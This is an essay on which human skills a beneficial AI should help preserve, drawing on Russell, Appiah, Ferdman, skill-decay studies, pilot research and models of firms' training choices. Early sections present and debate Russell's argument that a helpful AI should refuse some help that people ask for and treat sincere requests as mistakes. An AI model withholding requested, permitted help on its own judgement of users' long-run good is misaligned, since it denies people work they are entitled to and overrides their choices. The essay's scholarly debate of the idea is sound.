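# Choosing which human competences a beneficial AI should preserve

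## Why a helpful AI would have to choose among human skills

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, told the 80,000 Hours podcast in June 2020 that a properly designed machine would sometimes refuse to tie a person's shoelaces, as parents at some point stop tying a child's. Russell had in mind an artificial intelligence (AI) able to do nearly everything people now do for themselves. People served well by such a system would have little practical reason to use most of their abilities, and abilities fade without use. Someone then has to decide which human competences the system should help preserve and which it may let lapse. A competence is anything a person can do reliably, from a narrow skill such as long division to a broad capacity such as moral judgement.

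The problem belongs to AI alignment, which the Future of Life Institute's *Human Compatible* (2019), a podcast episode on Russell's book of that name, describes as the effort to match machine intelligence to human goals and values. The harm here comes from a machine that succeeds at the right goal, whereas the best-known alignment worry is a machine that pursues the wrong one. Russell calls this harm enfeeblement, a broad loss of competence and self-reliance through dependence on machines. In its notes to the interview, 80,000 Hours compares enfeebled people to lazy children in the care of machines, too undeveloped to know what they really want.

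### Russell's argument

The shoelace remark rests on a short argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. A beneficial machine has one purpose, which is to realize human preferences.
2. In the long run, people do not want to depend on machines so heavily that they lose their own capabilities and autonomy.
3. Some kinds of help, given often enough, would bring that loss about.
4. A beneficial machine will therefore withhold some help, including help that people ask for.

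What a helpful AI should do depends heavily on what counts as a preference. *If We Succeed*, an essay by Russell (2022) in the journal Daedalus, treats preferences as covering complete futures and their probabilities. On this view a person ranks whole ways that life might go, and a momentary wish is only a small part of any of them. Someone late for a train wants their shoelaces tied now, but may still prefer a life in which they can dress themselves to one in which they can't. A machine that serves the full ranking has to give that preference some weight.

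The machine also has to learn the ranking. Russell wants it to start out uncertain about human preferences and learn them from human behaviour, but people who ask for help all day seem to be showing that they want it. Russell replies that behaviour does not always reflect preference. A chess player who blunders did not want to lose, and people who burn fossil fuels do not want an uninhabitable planet. The machine must therefore allow for human shortsightedness when it infers preferences. That seems right as far as it goes, but it also lets the machine treat a sincere request as a mistake.

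Some of the best reasons to doubt the claim about long-run wishes come from Russell. Asked what people would do in a world without necessary work, Russell answered that people are extremely plastic and that what they find fulfilling depends on their culture. Russell's example was the novel *Never Let Me Go*, in which clones raised to supply organs accept this as their purpose. If people can adapt to that, they can surely adapt to comfortable dependence. A generation brought up by very helpful machines might not mind enfeeblement, and then the argument would give a machine no reason to hold back any help. Russell acknowledges the problem in *If We Succeed*, asking whether a machine should help the person of 2022, the person of 2035 or some average of the two. The argument is therefore strongest for people alive now who dislike the prospect of enfeeblement. Extending it to their grandchildren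 requires a further premise, perhaps that preferences formed by dependence count for less than those people would hold after informed and careful thought.

Robert Wiblin, who conducted the interview, raised a different doubt: people would go on learning out of curiosity, as many already do, and AI could make learning very entertaining. Russell thought this took curiosity too much for granted. Societies reward learning with grades, accolades and Nobel prizes because they have needed competent people, and Russell expected this system of rewards to decay quickly once the need went away. Neither could point to a test case, because the many people who now learn things of no use to their jobs grew up in schools and families that had to prepare them for work.

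Russell imagines that machines might "volunteer to stand back" and leave people to exert themselves. A sound argument for standing back would not guarantee that machines do this. Exertion is tiring, and developers may prefer to make machines slightly more helpful than is good for people.

### Why the argument leaves the choice open

If the argument succeeds, a beneficial machine would withhold some help, but the argument doesn't establish which help. The machine would be useless if it refused everything and would enfeeble its users if it refused nothing, but almost any policy between those extremes is consistent with the conclusion.

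Comparing a helpful AI to a parent who teaches a child to tie shoelaces makes the choice of skills look easier than it is. Tying shoelaces takes little effort to learn, and the child practices every day while dressing. A parent also has a list of things to teach, because the parent knows roughly what an adult in the same society has to be able to do. Once machines can do nearly everything, adults have to be able to do very little, so the AI has no such list. Critics reject the comparison for a different reason, that adults are not a machine's children.

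Skills take time to learn and more time to maintain. Russell estimates that people have spent about a trillion person-years over history learning to be competent human beings. Suppose, for illustration, that maintaining one skill takes an hour of practice a week, and that a person is willing to practice for ten hours a week. That person can maintain ten skills. If machines have taken over a hundred, the other ninety will be lost unless other people maintain them.

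It also takes money, and the usual reason for spending it disappears. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist, told 80,000 Hours in another interview that he expects investors to ask why they are still paying for human education once people no longer do productive work. He added that letting a human surgeon operate would come to look like letting a child who is visiting a parent's workplace do the surgery. Practice on real work also makes the work worse when the machine is better at it. *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026), a study of how firms invest in skill as AI improves, cites a meta-analysis in which people paired with an AI often did worse than the better of the two alone, especially when the AI was better than the person. Practicing on simulators avoids the harm to patients and customers, but it still takes time.

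So a machine that cares about people's long-run interests has to preserve some human skills at the expense of others, and it needs a criterion for choosing among them. Russell did not offer one, and told Wiblin that he had no solution to the enfeeblement problem.

### Losing a skill and never having it

Deskilling happens when a person or group loses a skill through lack of use. In never-skilling, people never acquire the skill because a machine did the work during the years of learning. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* credits both terms to Berzin and Topol, along with "mis-skilling", the bad habits people pick up from an AI's errors. In *AI In Dental Education*, Quinn (2026) describes how never-skilling might look in a dental school. A student who has AI produce every diagnosis and treatment plan can seem fluent, pass from year to year, and still lack the knowledge to treat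 a patient alone.

The distinction matters because the remedies differ. *AI as Teammate* (2026) points out that the remedy for deskilling is simple in principle, which is to bring back the practice. The loss is also fairly easy to detect, since earlier assessments show what the person used to be able to do. A never-skilled person has no such record and no old practice to bring back. Together, deskilling and never-skilling could plausibly cause a whole society to lose a skill. The people who had it get rusty, their successors never learn it, and eventually nobody is left who could teach it.

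Deskilling looks real enough to plan for, but the results below give little idea of how fast any particular skill would decline. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reviews the most discussed field result, a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues. After clinics introduced AI assistance for colonoscopy, experienced doctors' detection rate for adenomas, growths that can turn cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4% in procedures they did without AI. But the study was observational, so something other than disuse may have changed between the two periods. An earlier randomized trial had also found no benefit from the same class of AI assistance, which fits poorly with the idea that doctors came to depend on its help. *Charting a Course for AI in Medical Education* (Cottingham, 2026) mentions a report pointing the other way, in which radiology residents made fewer errors after examining X-rays with AI.

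*From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (2026) follows clinicians who used an AI system to plan radiation treatment. They became less skilled at planning a treatment by hand and at checking the quality of a finished plan. Checking matters for oversight, which means noticing, judging and correcting what an AI does. Planning by hand matters for recovery, which means carrying on, or starting again, when the AI fails or is unavailable. One planner feared that in a week-long outage the department would collapse before its staff had relearned how to work unaided. The evidence is mostly testimony, plus an informal exercise in which a couple of planners tried to work without the AI, but it does show that one department can need two skills for different purposes, and that keeping one will not automatically keep the other.

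### Appiah's three kinds of loss

In *The Age of De-Skilling*, an essay for The Atlantic, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah (2025) comes closer to a criterion than Russell does. He takes it as given that deskilling exists and argues that the word covers very different kinds of loss.

Some losses affect reserve skills, which people seldom need but must have when things go wrong. Appiah's example is the airline pilot who spends thousands of hours supervising the autopilot and freezes when it fails. Other losses, which Appiah calls constitutive, wear away judgement, imagination, empathy and other capacities that make people human. The example here is someone who learns to frame questions in the way that suits the system and to pick from the plausible replies it offers. This kind of loss need not cause a disaster, but the person's conversation gets shallower and they stop searching for the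 right word.

Appiah thinks most losses belong to neither of these groups and are benign. Telegraph operators had to be fluent in dots and dashes, but that fluency lost its purpose when the telegraph lines disappeared. Few people regret that they no longer scrub laundry by hand.

This classification is useful for sorting losses but less so for sorting skills, because the same skill can fall under more than one heading. Appiah retells the sociologist Richard Sennett's account of a Boston bakery. In the 1970s the bakers judged the bread by nose and eye, took pride in the craft, and burned their arms on the ovens. By the 1990s their successors were tapping icons on a screen. The bread was still good. The new workers knew that they weren't really bakers, and they earned less, but the job was now open to women and to a wider mix of people. Appiah uses the bakery to show both that weakening a skill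 can weaken a person's identity and that deskilling can widen access to a job. Both observations seem correct, and the classification gives no way to weigh one against the other to decide whether the loss was benign.

The benign cases also may not fully carry over to the AI that Russell describes. In many of Appiah's examples, people who gave up one skill moved on to higher-level work. Accountants who stopped adding up columns of figures took up tax strategy, and some pulp-mill operators, freed from manual work, spent more time anticipating problems. If a machine does the tax strategy as well, the accountant has no higher-level work to move to. This objection doesn't apply to the laundry example, where the gain was simply relief from drudgery. But it does make the long record of harmless losses under earlier tools weaker evidence than it first appears that losses under AI would be harmless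 too.

### What a criterion has to settle

For the radiotherapy department, a full answer would have to specify which skill to keep: planning by hand, checking plans, or the broader clinical judgement that both draw on. It would also have to specify how well staff must perform it. A hospital that only wants to get through a week without its AI can accept simple plans that take longer to make, as long as they are safe. A hospital that wants its staff to catch the AI's mistakes needs people who can recognize a bad plan that looks good, which may well be harder.

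Another choice is how many people should keep a skill. Appiah observes that a reserve skill often need not be universal so long as it exists somewhere in the system, which is why a navy can make do with a few officers who navigate by the stars. When practice time is limited, spreading it among more people lowers the standard each can reach. A department with twenty planners and 200 hours a year for practice could give two of them 100 hours each, so that both can plan from scratch, or give all twenty ten hours each, so that everyone has some feel for what a plan should look like. The pair would be more use in an outage, but the twenty might be more use on an ordinary day, when any one of them may be approving the AI's work. For a capacity such as judgement, which Appiah regards as a daily practice, it would not be enough for a few specialists to keep it.

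A criterion must also cover how long to preserve a skill. A hospital might keep manual planning only until it has a second, independent system as a backup. It might let the skill lapse sooner if people could relearn it quickly, and AI may help them do so. Appiah describes a randomized trial in a Harvard physics course in which students learned more from a purpose-built AI tutor than from a well-taught class, though a study of Turkish high-school students found no real gains from a tutor bot. Relearning from an AI doesn't help if the skill is needed when the AI is down.

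Finally, somebody must have the authority to make these choices. The hospital, the profession, the patients and the planners themselves could each claim it, and so in a sense could the AI, if its designers have told it to look after people's long-run interests. Belshaw (2026), in *On deskilling, mis-skilling, and never-skilling*, treats who gets to decide that a skill has lost its value as the central question, and reserves the word "unlearning" for deskilling that a person chooses. Appiah's essay ends with the related thought that the one skill people must not lose is knowing which skills matter. If that is right, leaving the whole choice to a machine is risky even when it chooses well, because people would get no practice in choosing. This would also be a problem for Russell's machine, which learns what people want from what they do, because people who can no longer tell which of their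 abilities matter would give it very little to learn from.

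## Tasks, skills and capacities: what exactly can be lost

Whether people lose anything worth preserving when they stop doing long division depends on how we describe what they could do before. Long division is a method for getting an answer on paper, and any phone gives the same answer faster. Number sense, a feel for whether an answer is roughly the right size, is harder to give up, because someone without it won't notice a bill that is ten times too high. Reasoning about quantity seems to be part of being able to think at all. All three descriptions can fit a child doing a single sum, but they may lead to different conclusions about what is worth preserving.

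This matters because people can have one of these competences without another. *Children's arithmetic skills do not transfer between applied and academic mathematics* (Banerjee, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2025) reports on surveys of children who sell goods in Indian markets. In Kolkata, researchers posing as customers bought unusual quantities from 201 children, for example 800 grams of potatoes at 20 rupees a kilogram and 1.4 kilograms of onions at 15, and paid with a large note. For each purchase, at least 95% of the children got the sums right by their second try, mostly in their heads. Only 32% could divide a three-digit number by a single digit on a standard school test. In Delhi, pupils who did not work in markets did better than working children at written division (56% against 15%), yet only 1% of the pupils could solve an applied market problem that more than a third of the working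 children solved. The Delhi comparison is rough because the two groups differed in other ways, including an extra grade of schooling for the pupils, but the Kolkata results compare the same children on both kinds of task.

So a school that kept teaching division could not assume it was preserving the arithmetic people use in a market. The choice of description is also easy to abuse, because a company that wants its system to take over an activity can pick whichever description suits it. If the description is broad enough, almost nothing is ever lost, since people who no longer write letters or read long texts still "communicate". A narrow enough description makes every loss trivial, because hardly anyone needs to be able to write a cover letter in particular.

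### Ferdman's distinction

In *AI deskilling is a structural problem*, the philosopher Avigail Ferdman (2025) distinguishes skills from core human capacities. Skills are kinds of expertise, such as hunting, basket-weaving, coding or navigating. Throughout history, people have let such skills go as technology freed their time for other skills, and the loss may be harmless. The core capacities are the abilities to know, to create, to form meaningful relationships and to exert one's will. Ferdman thinks a decline in any of these is always worrying.

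Knowing includes practical wisdom and forming beliefs for good reasons, and relationships include morality, friendship and love. The will is the ability to make an effort and persevere, and Ferdman gives it a special place because developing any of the other capacities is hard work. She says "always" because, on her account of the good life, people flourish by exercising their capacities well. Someone who reaches the summit of Everest by helicopter gets the view but misses what makes the climb valuable, an idea that theories of achievement develop further. A reader who rejects this account of the good life can still worry about losing capacities, but would need another reason and might allow exceptions.

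Ferdman's account of how people build a capacity comes from the philosophy of skill. People need control over the activity, meaning they can start it without a prompt and adjust what they do as they go. Her example of weak control is a scheduling app that slots tasks into the day and reminds its user to take a break. The user may follow the plan perfectly and still get little practice in planning. People also need long habituation, with many different cases and a fair amount of failure, because instruction is not enough. Finally, they need other people, such as a good mentor who teaches the novice how to do the thing and why it is worth doing well, until the novice values it too. Ferdman thinks this is much harder without meeting in person.

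The point about mentors explains how a loss could become permanent without anyone objecting. People who develop a capacity only to a shallow level never learn to value its deeper levels, so they have no wish to reach them and cannot pass them on. This is a mechanism for the comfortable dependence that Russell's argument could not handle.

The empirical case that AI is already eroding a core capacity is weaker than the philosophical one. Ferdman cites a study by Gerlich, among others, as evidence that AI erodes critical thinking. According to *Four Types of LLM Reliance and Their Predictors Among Undergraduate Writers* (2026), Gerlich studied 666 adults in the UK and found a strong negative correlation (−0.68) between AI tool use and critical thinking performance. But this may be because people who were already worse at critical thinking turned to AI more.

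The distinction is also difficult to apply. Ferdman's examples of domain expertise include writing as well as basket-weaving, but many people work out what they think by writing. Whether they can safely lose the skill depends on how much of their thinking they do that way. The distinction gives the right kind of answer only after someone has separately established which capacities a skill exercises.

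### Yao's three kinds of obsolescence

Kai Yao (2026), in *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?*, gets closer by separating three claims that people often run together:

- **Task obsolescence:** most people no longer need to do the task. Few people now grind grain or calculate with logarithm tables.
- **Skill obsolescence:** the technique is less worth teaching. Yao notes that this is rarely complete. A physician may stop doing calculations by hand but still has to notice when a number is clinically implausible.
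- **Formative obsolescence:** the practice through which people developed a capacity no longer matters, because they can get its output without it.

The fact that a task is obsolete doesn't by itself show that practising it is obsolete too, so the familiar argument that students needn't write essays because AI can write them is unsupported. Yao suggests asking what the exercise did. It may have only produced a product, or it may also have taught people to judge evidence and to see when they should resist a result. Yao assumes for the sake of argument that the AI carries out every task flawlessly, so the question still applies as the systems improve.

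Yao is mainly concerned with the capacities people need to answer for work they have delegated, and Ferdman with those that make up a good life. The question about exercises is useful for either purpose.

### What a student essay was for

The research essays that universities set their students are nearly worthless as products, because nobody but the teacher needs to read them. Their main use was to show the teacher whether a student had understood the material and could judge a source. Now that AI can search, summarize and draft, a good essay no longer shows either. *Four Types of LLM Reliance and Their Predictors Among Undergraduate Writers* describes an experiment with 117 participants in which those who had ChatGPT's help wrote the highest-scoring essays but showed no matching gain in knowledge or in applying it elsewhere. The traditional essay, written at home and marked as a finished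 text, is therefore close to obsolete as a test.

Writing the essay also trained several things, one of which was the skill of producing clear prose. People may be able to learn some of that skill with AI and with less work. Lira, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Coach not crutch*, taught participants five principles of professional writing, then had some practice on a cover letter with an AI tool and others alone. On a later test without AI, those who had practiced with the tool wrote better letters, by 0.38 of a standard deviation, and they still did better the next day. In a further experiment, people who only looked at a letter the AI had rewritten improved just as much. If an example can teach a skill this quickly, letting the skill lapse is not a great risk. But the practice lasted about four minutes, which is too short to test Ferdman's claim about long habituation. The main measure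 was how well a letter followed the five principles, and a cover letter demands little of the reasoning that an essay does.

Participants who used the tool also put in less effort, typing roughly a quarter as many keystrokes as those who practiced alone. This is a pure gain for someone who only wants to write better letters. But if the exercise was also meant to train perseverance, participants who used the tool improved their writing without getting that training.

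The essay also trained students to take an argument apart, and there is some evidence that drawing diagrams of arguments can train this too. Cullen, Fan and colleagues (2018), in *Improving analytical reasoning and argument understanding*, studied a twelve-week seminar at Princeton in which first-year students diagrammed the arguments in philosophy papers. On the logical reasoning section of the American law school admission test, seminar students answered 2.6 more questions correctly at the end of the term than at the start, while a comparison group answered about 0.5 more. A grader who did not know who had written each essay also rated the seminar students' essays higher than those from a parallel lecture course.

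That looks like a good substitute, with some reservations. Cullen and colleagues could not assign students to the seminar at random, and the comparison group had no training in argument analysis. Seminar students spent more than five hours a week on problem sets and got detailed individual feedback, which might have helped them just as much without the diagrams. They also kept writing essays, so the result suggests that diagrams can improve an education that includes essays, but it doesn't show that diagrams could replace essays. An AI can presumably draw the diagrams too, so a teacher would have to protect the new exercise like the old one.

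Diagrams of assigned texts do not teach students to choose sources, so Yao would keep the research essay for that purpose. Students would also briefly justify their main sources, compare an AI-generated claim with the primary source, and respond to an objection they had not seen before. If the essays improved but students repeatedly failed to defend their choice of sources, the university would revise the task or bring back guided practice. Yao does not test this design, but usefully states in advance what would count as failure.

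Whether the essay can be replaced therefore depends on what it is for. The university can drop the finished text as proof of learning, and students can probably pick up some of the polish from an AI. They still need practice in analyzing arguments and weighing sources, though possibly in another form. To build perseverance, they need difficult work, which doesn't have to involve writing. None of these exercises is an obvious substitute for finding one's own words, which Appiah feared people would stop doing.

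### Can a capacity survive the loss of its skills?

One objection to this approach is that people always reason about something specific, such as contracts, engines or a quarrel between their children, and they use particular skills to do it rather than a general ability to reason. If a capacity exists only in such skills, an AI cannot protect the capacity while letting every skill be lost.

The objection is correct about losing every skill, but it does not follow that people must keep any particular one, because one skill may substitute for another. Ferdman accepts this when she discusses AI assistants that plan people's lives. She sees no problem with handing over the planning if doing so lets someone develop and exercise the same capacities in other activities.

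When activities can substitute for one another, though, handovers that each look harmless can add up to a loss. Suppose someone exercises judgement in ten activities, any of which could stand in for the others. Handing one to a machine is harmless because nine remain, and the same reasoning applies to each later handover, until the person has little left to judge. Ferdman makes a related point, that machines taking over writing, planning, navigation, decisions and entertainment together may leave people too little to practice on. An AI that assessed skills one at a time would miss this. It has to consider what a person would still be doing after all the handovers it has in view.

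Substitution also assumes that practising one skill maintains the capacities that another skill used to exercise. Psychologists study the closely related question of transfer of learning. *Cognitive Training* defines near transfer as carrying a skill into a closely related domain, such as from algebra to geometry, and far transfer as carrying it into a loosely related one, such as from algebra to Chinese. An old theory by Thorndike and Woodworth holds that transfer depends on how many features the two domains share. *Does chess instruction improve mathematical problem-solving ability?* explains that the theory therefore predicts near transfer will be common and far transfer rare.

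Most of the evidence fits that prediction. In *Does Far Transfer Exist?*, Sala and Gobet (2017) combined studies of whether chess lessons, music lessons and memory training improve children's general cognitive abilities and school results. The average effects were small to moderate, but they were smaller in higher-quality experiments, and Sala and Gobet concluded that far transfer rarely occurs. Teaching critical thinking works better, mainly on tasks similar to those taught. Clearing House Unterricht (2023) reports an average effect of 0.57 on critical thinking about specific content and 0.30 on generic critical thinking skills. *Easier Said Than Taught* (2026), a review of research on college students, likewise finds that teaching critical thinking within a subject helps in similar contexts, but that transfer to new situations is still hard to achieve.

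One of the better exceptions comes from a large randomized trial of a reading program in thirty American schools. In *Mapping the Mechanisms of Interdisciplinary Learning Transfer from Reading to Math Achievement*, Gilbert and Kim (2026) found that children who received the full three years of the program scored higher in mathematics 14 months after it ended, and that their better reading explained about half of the gain. However, the state's mathematics test consisted mostly of word problems, so the two domains overlapped more than their names suggest. The program also lasted far longer than a typical course of chess lessons, and long, broad practice may well carry over in a way that a single hobby does not.

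Because skills transfer weakly, people can probably give up a narrow skill without losing distant ones: if learning chess does little for mathematics, forgetting chess should do it little harm. But weak transfer also means that logic puzzles won't keep people's reasoning in good order if machines handle everything else. Both conclusions are tentative, because these studies measure what an extra course adds for people who already use their minds all day, and taking most mental work away could have a quite different effect.

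Weak transfer also suggests that a capacity such as reasoning may be several different competences that share a name. If so, preserving "reasoning" means keeping people in practice at each of them. That is a reason to count two performances as one competence only if practice at either keeps people able to do both. By this standard, the arithmetic of the Kolkata market and the arithmetic of the school test are separate competences, and someone has to decide whether to preserve each. Analyzing an argument in a diagram and analyzing it in an essay might be the same competence, but finding out would take a trial in which some students drew diagrams and wrote no essays until the final test.

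## Skills kept in reserve in case AI fails

The most obvious reason to preserve any of these competences is that the AI might stop working. If a hospital's treatment-planning system fails, the hospital can treat its patients only if someone still knows how to plan treatment. Like insurance, a reserve skill has to be maintained every year, even though in most years it isn't needed.

### The insurance criterion

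The comparison suggests a rule for choosing. A skill is worth keeping if

p × L × a > c

where p is the chance that the AI fails in a given year, L is the loss if it fails and nobody can take over, a is the share of that loss that skilled people could avert, and c is the yearly cost of keeping them skilled.

Suppose an AI schedules all of a country's rail freight. It has a 1% chance of failing in any year, a failure would cost $10 billion, and human dispatchers could avert 30% of that. Keeping the dispatchers in practice then saves $30 million a year on average, so if it costs $20 million a year, the country should pay. If engineers reduce the chance of failure to 0.1%, the average saving falls to $3 million, and the country should let the skill go. The saving equals the cost when the chance of failure is about 0.67% a year, or one failure in 150 years.

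The rule is based only on averages. People who insure a house knowingly pay more than they expect to get back, because a fire could ruin them. A country could reasonably do the same to protect itself against a failure it would struggle to survive. Following the rule therefore probably means giving up skills a little too readily when the possible loss is enormous.

How much loss people can prevent when AI fails depends on how quickly the failure unfolds. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Bainbridge (1983) wrote about industrial plants and cockpits, where some failures run their course in seconds. Bainbridge thought only a reliable automatic response could handle these, and that if engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the plant. Keeping people in practice would not help with such fast failures. People can do more about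 slower ones, but someone who takes over from a machine without warning has had no time to get a feel for what the process is doing. Operators who ran plants by hand used to arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to do this. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) extends the point to present-day AI agents, whose users lose skill and also lose track of the context.

The formula also leaves out time. Skills fade at different speeds, and people can sometimes relearn them before most of the damage is done.

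### How fast skills fade

*Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) pooled 189 results from some fifty articles. In a typical experiment, people trained to a set standard, went without practice for a while and then took another test. They lost almost nothing within a day, but after more than a year their scores had fallen by 1.4 standard deviations, which would put the average person below roughly nine in ten of those who had just finished training.

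That last figure rests on only three results, and the paper's detailed analysis puts it nearer 1.3. In between, the losses do not grow steadily. They average about 1.0 for gaps of one to seven days and 0.65 for gaps of one to three months. Most of the results came from laboratories, and the studies tested different tasks at different intervals, so the numbers do not show how any one skill fades over time. A smaller meta-analysis, *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, found an average loss of only 0.38 and no clear linear relationship with the length of the gap.

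The differences between kinds of task are more useful for choosing which skills to preserve. Arthur and colleagues found that people lost an average of 1.15 standard deviations on cognitive tasks and 0.75 on physical ones. They also lost far more accuracy (1.00) than speed (0.32), although neither comparison accounts for how long people had gone without practice.

The best available guide to how fast skills fade is *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), which draws on 457 reports about procedures with a physical component. People who didn't use a skill lost half the accuracy they had gained in training after about 6.5 months, and half the speed after about 13 months. An organization that needs accurate work from its reserve should probably schedule refreshers more than twice a year, at least for people who have only recently learned the job. People who kept practicing well after they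 first got it right seem to forget more slowly. Earlier reviews rated this extra practice among the most important influences on retention, but Arthur and colleagues had too few results to confirm it.

### Pilots who seldom fly by hand

Bainbridge's best-known argument is about people who watch a machine for years and must then take over from it. Physical skills deteriorate without use, so a formerly expert operator may be a beginner again by the time the alarm sounds. The alarm also means that something unusual is happening, so the operator needs more skill than normal. Bainbridge also worried that the automated plants of 1983 relied on operators who had learned the work by hand, and that later generations would lack those skills. Bainbridge's final irony is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in training.

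Some operators seem to have understood this on their own. Bainbridge knew of a plant where managers had to be present on the night shift to stop operators from switching the process to manual.

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots with an average of almost 18,000 flight hours. The pilots flew arrivals and approaches to Memphis in a NASA simulator while the researchers varied how much of the automation was available to them. A copilot working for the researchers carried out routine tasks on request but gave no advice.

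The pilots still flew well by hand. Only two of the 16 said they ever practiced with both the autopilot and its steering guidance off, yet with both off, the group strayed off course on just one of 48 arrival assignments. They missed assigned speeds and altitudes somewhat more often than with the autopilot on, but the difference was not statistically significant.

The pilots did much worse at navigating without the flight computer. None of them practiced it, and only one completed the sequence without a significant error. Three descended below the published minimum altitude, and six flew the wrong heading after breaking off the landing. They made these errors because they lost track of where they were and what came next, though nearly all of them could still operate the older radio equipment.

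The researchers also secretly disabled the warning system and made instruments fail. Pilots almost always noticed that something was wrong, but many could not work out what to do. When the airspeed readings became unreliable, 15 of the 16 pilots followed them until the stall warning went off, and half set it off at least four times. Pilots whose minds wandered more during the session made more navigation errors and struggled longer with the false airspeed.

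Casner and colleagues had no earlier scores for these pilots, so they could not measure how much anyone had declined. Their results do match a 1971 experiment in which pilots who stopped flying for four months kept most of their control skills but lost much of their ability to recall procedures and keep track of position. Aviation rules reflect the same difference. According to Casner and colleagues, pilots can go almost two years without flying and still fly alone in conditions where they can see their way, but only six months if they want to fly on instruments.

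"Manual flying" is therefore at least two competences, and the one people picture when they worry about autopilots is easier to keep. An airline with a fixed training budget would do better to spend it on navigation and diagnosis, but the kind of practice matters. Pilots who sometimes rehearsed puzzling instrument readings in their airline's training did no better than the rest, possibly because the drills covered only a few familiar failures. Bainbridge had pointed out that nobody can simulate an unknown fault, and recommended teaching general problem-solving strategies. Training that covers only past emergencies may cost as much as good training and prevent much less harm.

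### Relearning after a failure

People can recover some faded skills quickly. *Reacquisition of Skills by Combat Engineers Mobilized From the Individual Ready Reserve* (Wisher, Kern and colleagues, 1994) reports on five days of retraining for former American soldiers who had left active duty between seven months and more than ten years earlier. By the end, 75% of those who had served a full tour passed a test of job knowledge, compared with 53% of those who had completed only their initial training. Aptitude made a larger difference, with 93% of soldiers in the upper half of the army's aptitude scale passing, compared with 47% in the lower half. Time away made no systematic difference. The soldiers were volunteers doing set procedures, and Wisher and colleagues warn against extending the finding to other kinds of skill.

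The simple formula can overstate the value of upkeep. It should count only the extra loss that practiced people avert, compared with people who relearn after the failure. Suppose the rail dispatchers could relearn their work in two weeks, and the AI would be down for two months. Dispatchers who relearned might avert 20% of the loss, while practiced ones would avert 30%. Upkeep then saves $10 million a year, not $30 million, which is less than its $20 million cost. If the outage lasted only three days, relearning would avert nothing, and upkeep would still save $30 million a year.

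Keeping skills in practice is therefore most valuable when a failure is slow enough for people to respond but ends before they could relearn those skills. One example is the week-long outage that the radiotherapy planner feared would overwhelm the department. Even in a longer outage, somebody has to do the work at the start and teach the others.

People can't relearn a skill they never learned, so a society can rely on relearning for only about the length of a career. *AI Debris* (2026) adds that organizations that remove an AI system often expect human abilities to return on their own, but then find that they lack skilled staff and the unwritten knowledge those staff had.

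### Records and the number of holders

Perhaps a society could let the skill go and keep good instructions. The makers of American nuclear weapons did something like this by accident with Fogbank, a secret material for warheads. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, the agency responsible kept few records of how to make it and lost many experienced staff to retirement after closing the plant. The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes* reports that when the agency decided in 2000 to make it again, most of the original workers were gone, and staff had to reconstruct the process from historical records. The agency also needed a new facility. It eventually succeeded, and the Center reports that the new material is at least as good as the old.

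The Rocky Flats plant in Colorado made most of the plutonium cores in the American stockpile. Los Alamos National Laboratory says the plant's workers documented everything until it shut in 1989, after which the boxes of records went into a vault and people nearly forgot about them.

Records can evidently replace practitioners when there is time to rebuild and experts in related work can interpret them. They are much less useful in a sudden failure. Bainbridge thought written procedures were inadequate for operators facing unfamiliar events, because procedures can't cover every possibility. People also need to be able to find the records without the AI, which is easy to overlook if they usually find things through it.

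The number of people who should keep a skill is harder to settle. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) notes that earlier work on checking AI leaves open how much human capacity an organization needs when an automated check fails, how long that capacity lasts and how long it takes to rebuild. The same gap exists for reserve skills, but a simple calculation shows why the bare minimum is too few. Suppose an emergency takes two planners, and each person who still has the skill has a 70% chance of being reachable and competent on the day. The hospital then has a 49% chance of coping with two such people and a 97% chance with five.

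This assumes that people become unavailable independently of one another, but a team hired in the same years tends to retire together, as the Fogbank staff may have done. The number also depends on where the work must be done. A navy that wants each ship to manage without satellites needs a navigator on each ship, however good the experts ashore are. Some of the holders must also be able to teach, or the skill will be lost when they are gone.

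Money for maintaining skills does not always go to the right people either. The GAO, which audits federal spending for the US Congress, found that the Army's first priority in training these reservists was professional education, because officers needed it for promotion. Refresher training for reservists the Army would need in the first 30 days of a mobilization had lower priority.

### What a firm would choose

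Much of the upkeep would fall to employers, who may not choose what is best for everyone else. In *Managing the Human Fallback*, Singh, Ghosh and Dai model an employer's choice over two periods, in each of which the AI either works or fails. When it works, output depends mainly on the AI's capability. When it fails, the worker does the job alone, and output equals the worker's skill. The firm chooses engagement, meaning how much of the work to route through the worker instead of leaving it to the AI. The workers of interest are less skilled than the AI, so engaging them lowers output today, but it also affects their skill in the next period.

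If the AI's capability is α, its probability of failure is π, the worker's skill is s and engagement is h, the worker's skill changes from one period to the next by

(1 − π) × [h(φπ + γ) − γ] × (α − s)

Here φ is the rate at which workers learn, and γ is the rate at which their skill erodes when the AI does the work. Multiplying out the brackets gives the product φπ(1 − π), which represents the assumption that workers learn from a working AI and also need failures to practice on. Skill holds steady when h equals γ/(φπ + γ).

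The first case is a firm whose workers cannot leave. In the final period, the firm has no future to prepare for, so it hands all the work to the AI. In the earlier period, it engages workers only so that they can take over if the AI later fails, and it aims to bring them all to the same target level of skill. Skill beyond that level would cost more in lost output and higher wages than it would bring in when the AI failed. The least-skilled workers get the most engagement because they are furthest from the target. They also learn more from each unit of engagement, and their wages rise less as they improve. Workers who would stay above the target without engagement get none, and their skill erodes.

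This policy suits failures that call for many adequate workers, but it looks much worse when a few excellent ones are needed, such as people who can diagnose a fault nobody has seen before. Workers in the model do not affect one another's output, so an expert cannot lead out-of-practice colleagues through a crisis, and the firm has little reason to value the expert's extra skill.

When workers can change jobs, the pattern may reverse. Singh, Ghosh and Dai imagine two identical firms that pay the same market wage, so they compete for workers by offering a chance to build skill. This offer works best on skilled workers just below the AI's level, because engaging them sacrifices little output and extra skill raises their future wages the most. But workers take their skill with them when they leave. In one of the paper's numerical examples, one firm engages its workers fully while its rival does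 nothing and draws on the same pool later, and the rival earns more, 7.73 per worker against 7.47. If workers care only weakly about learning, both firms typically invest less than a single firm would.

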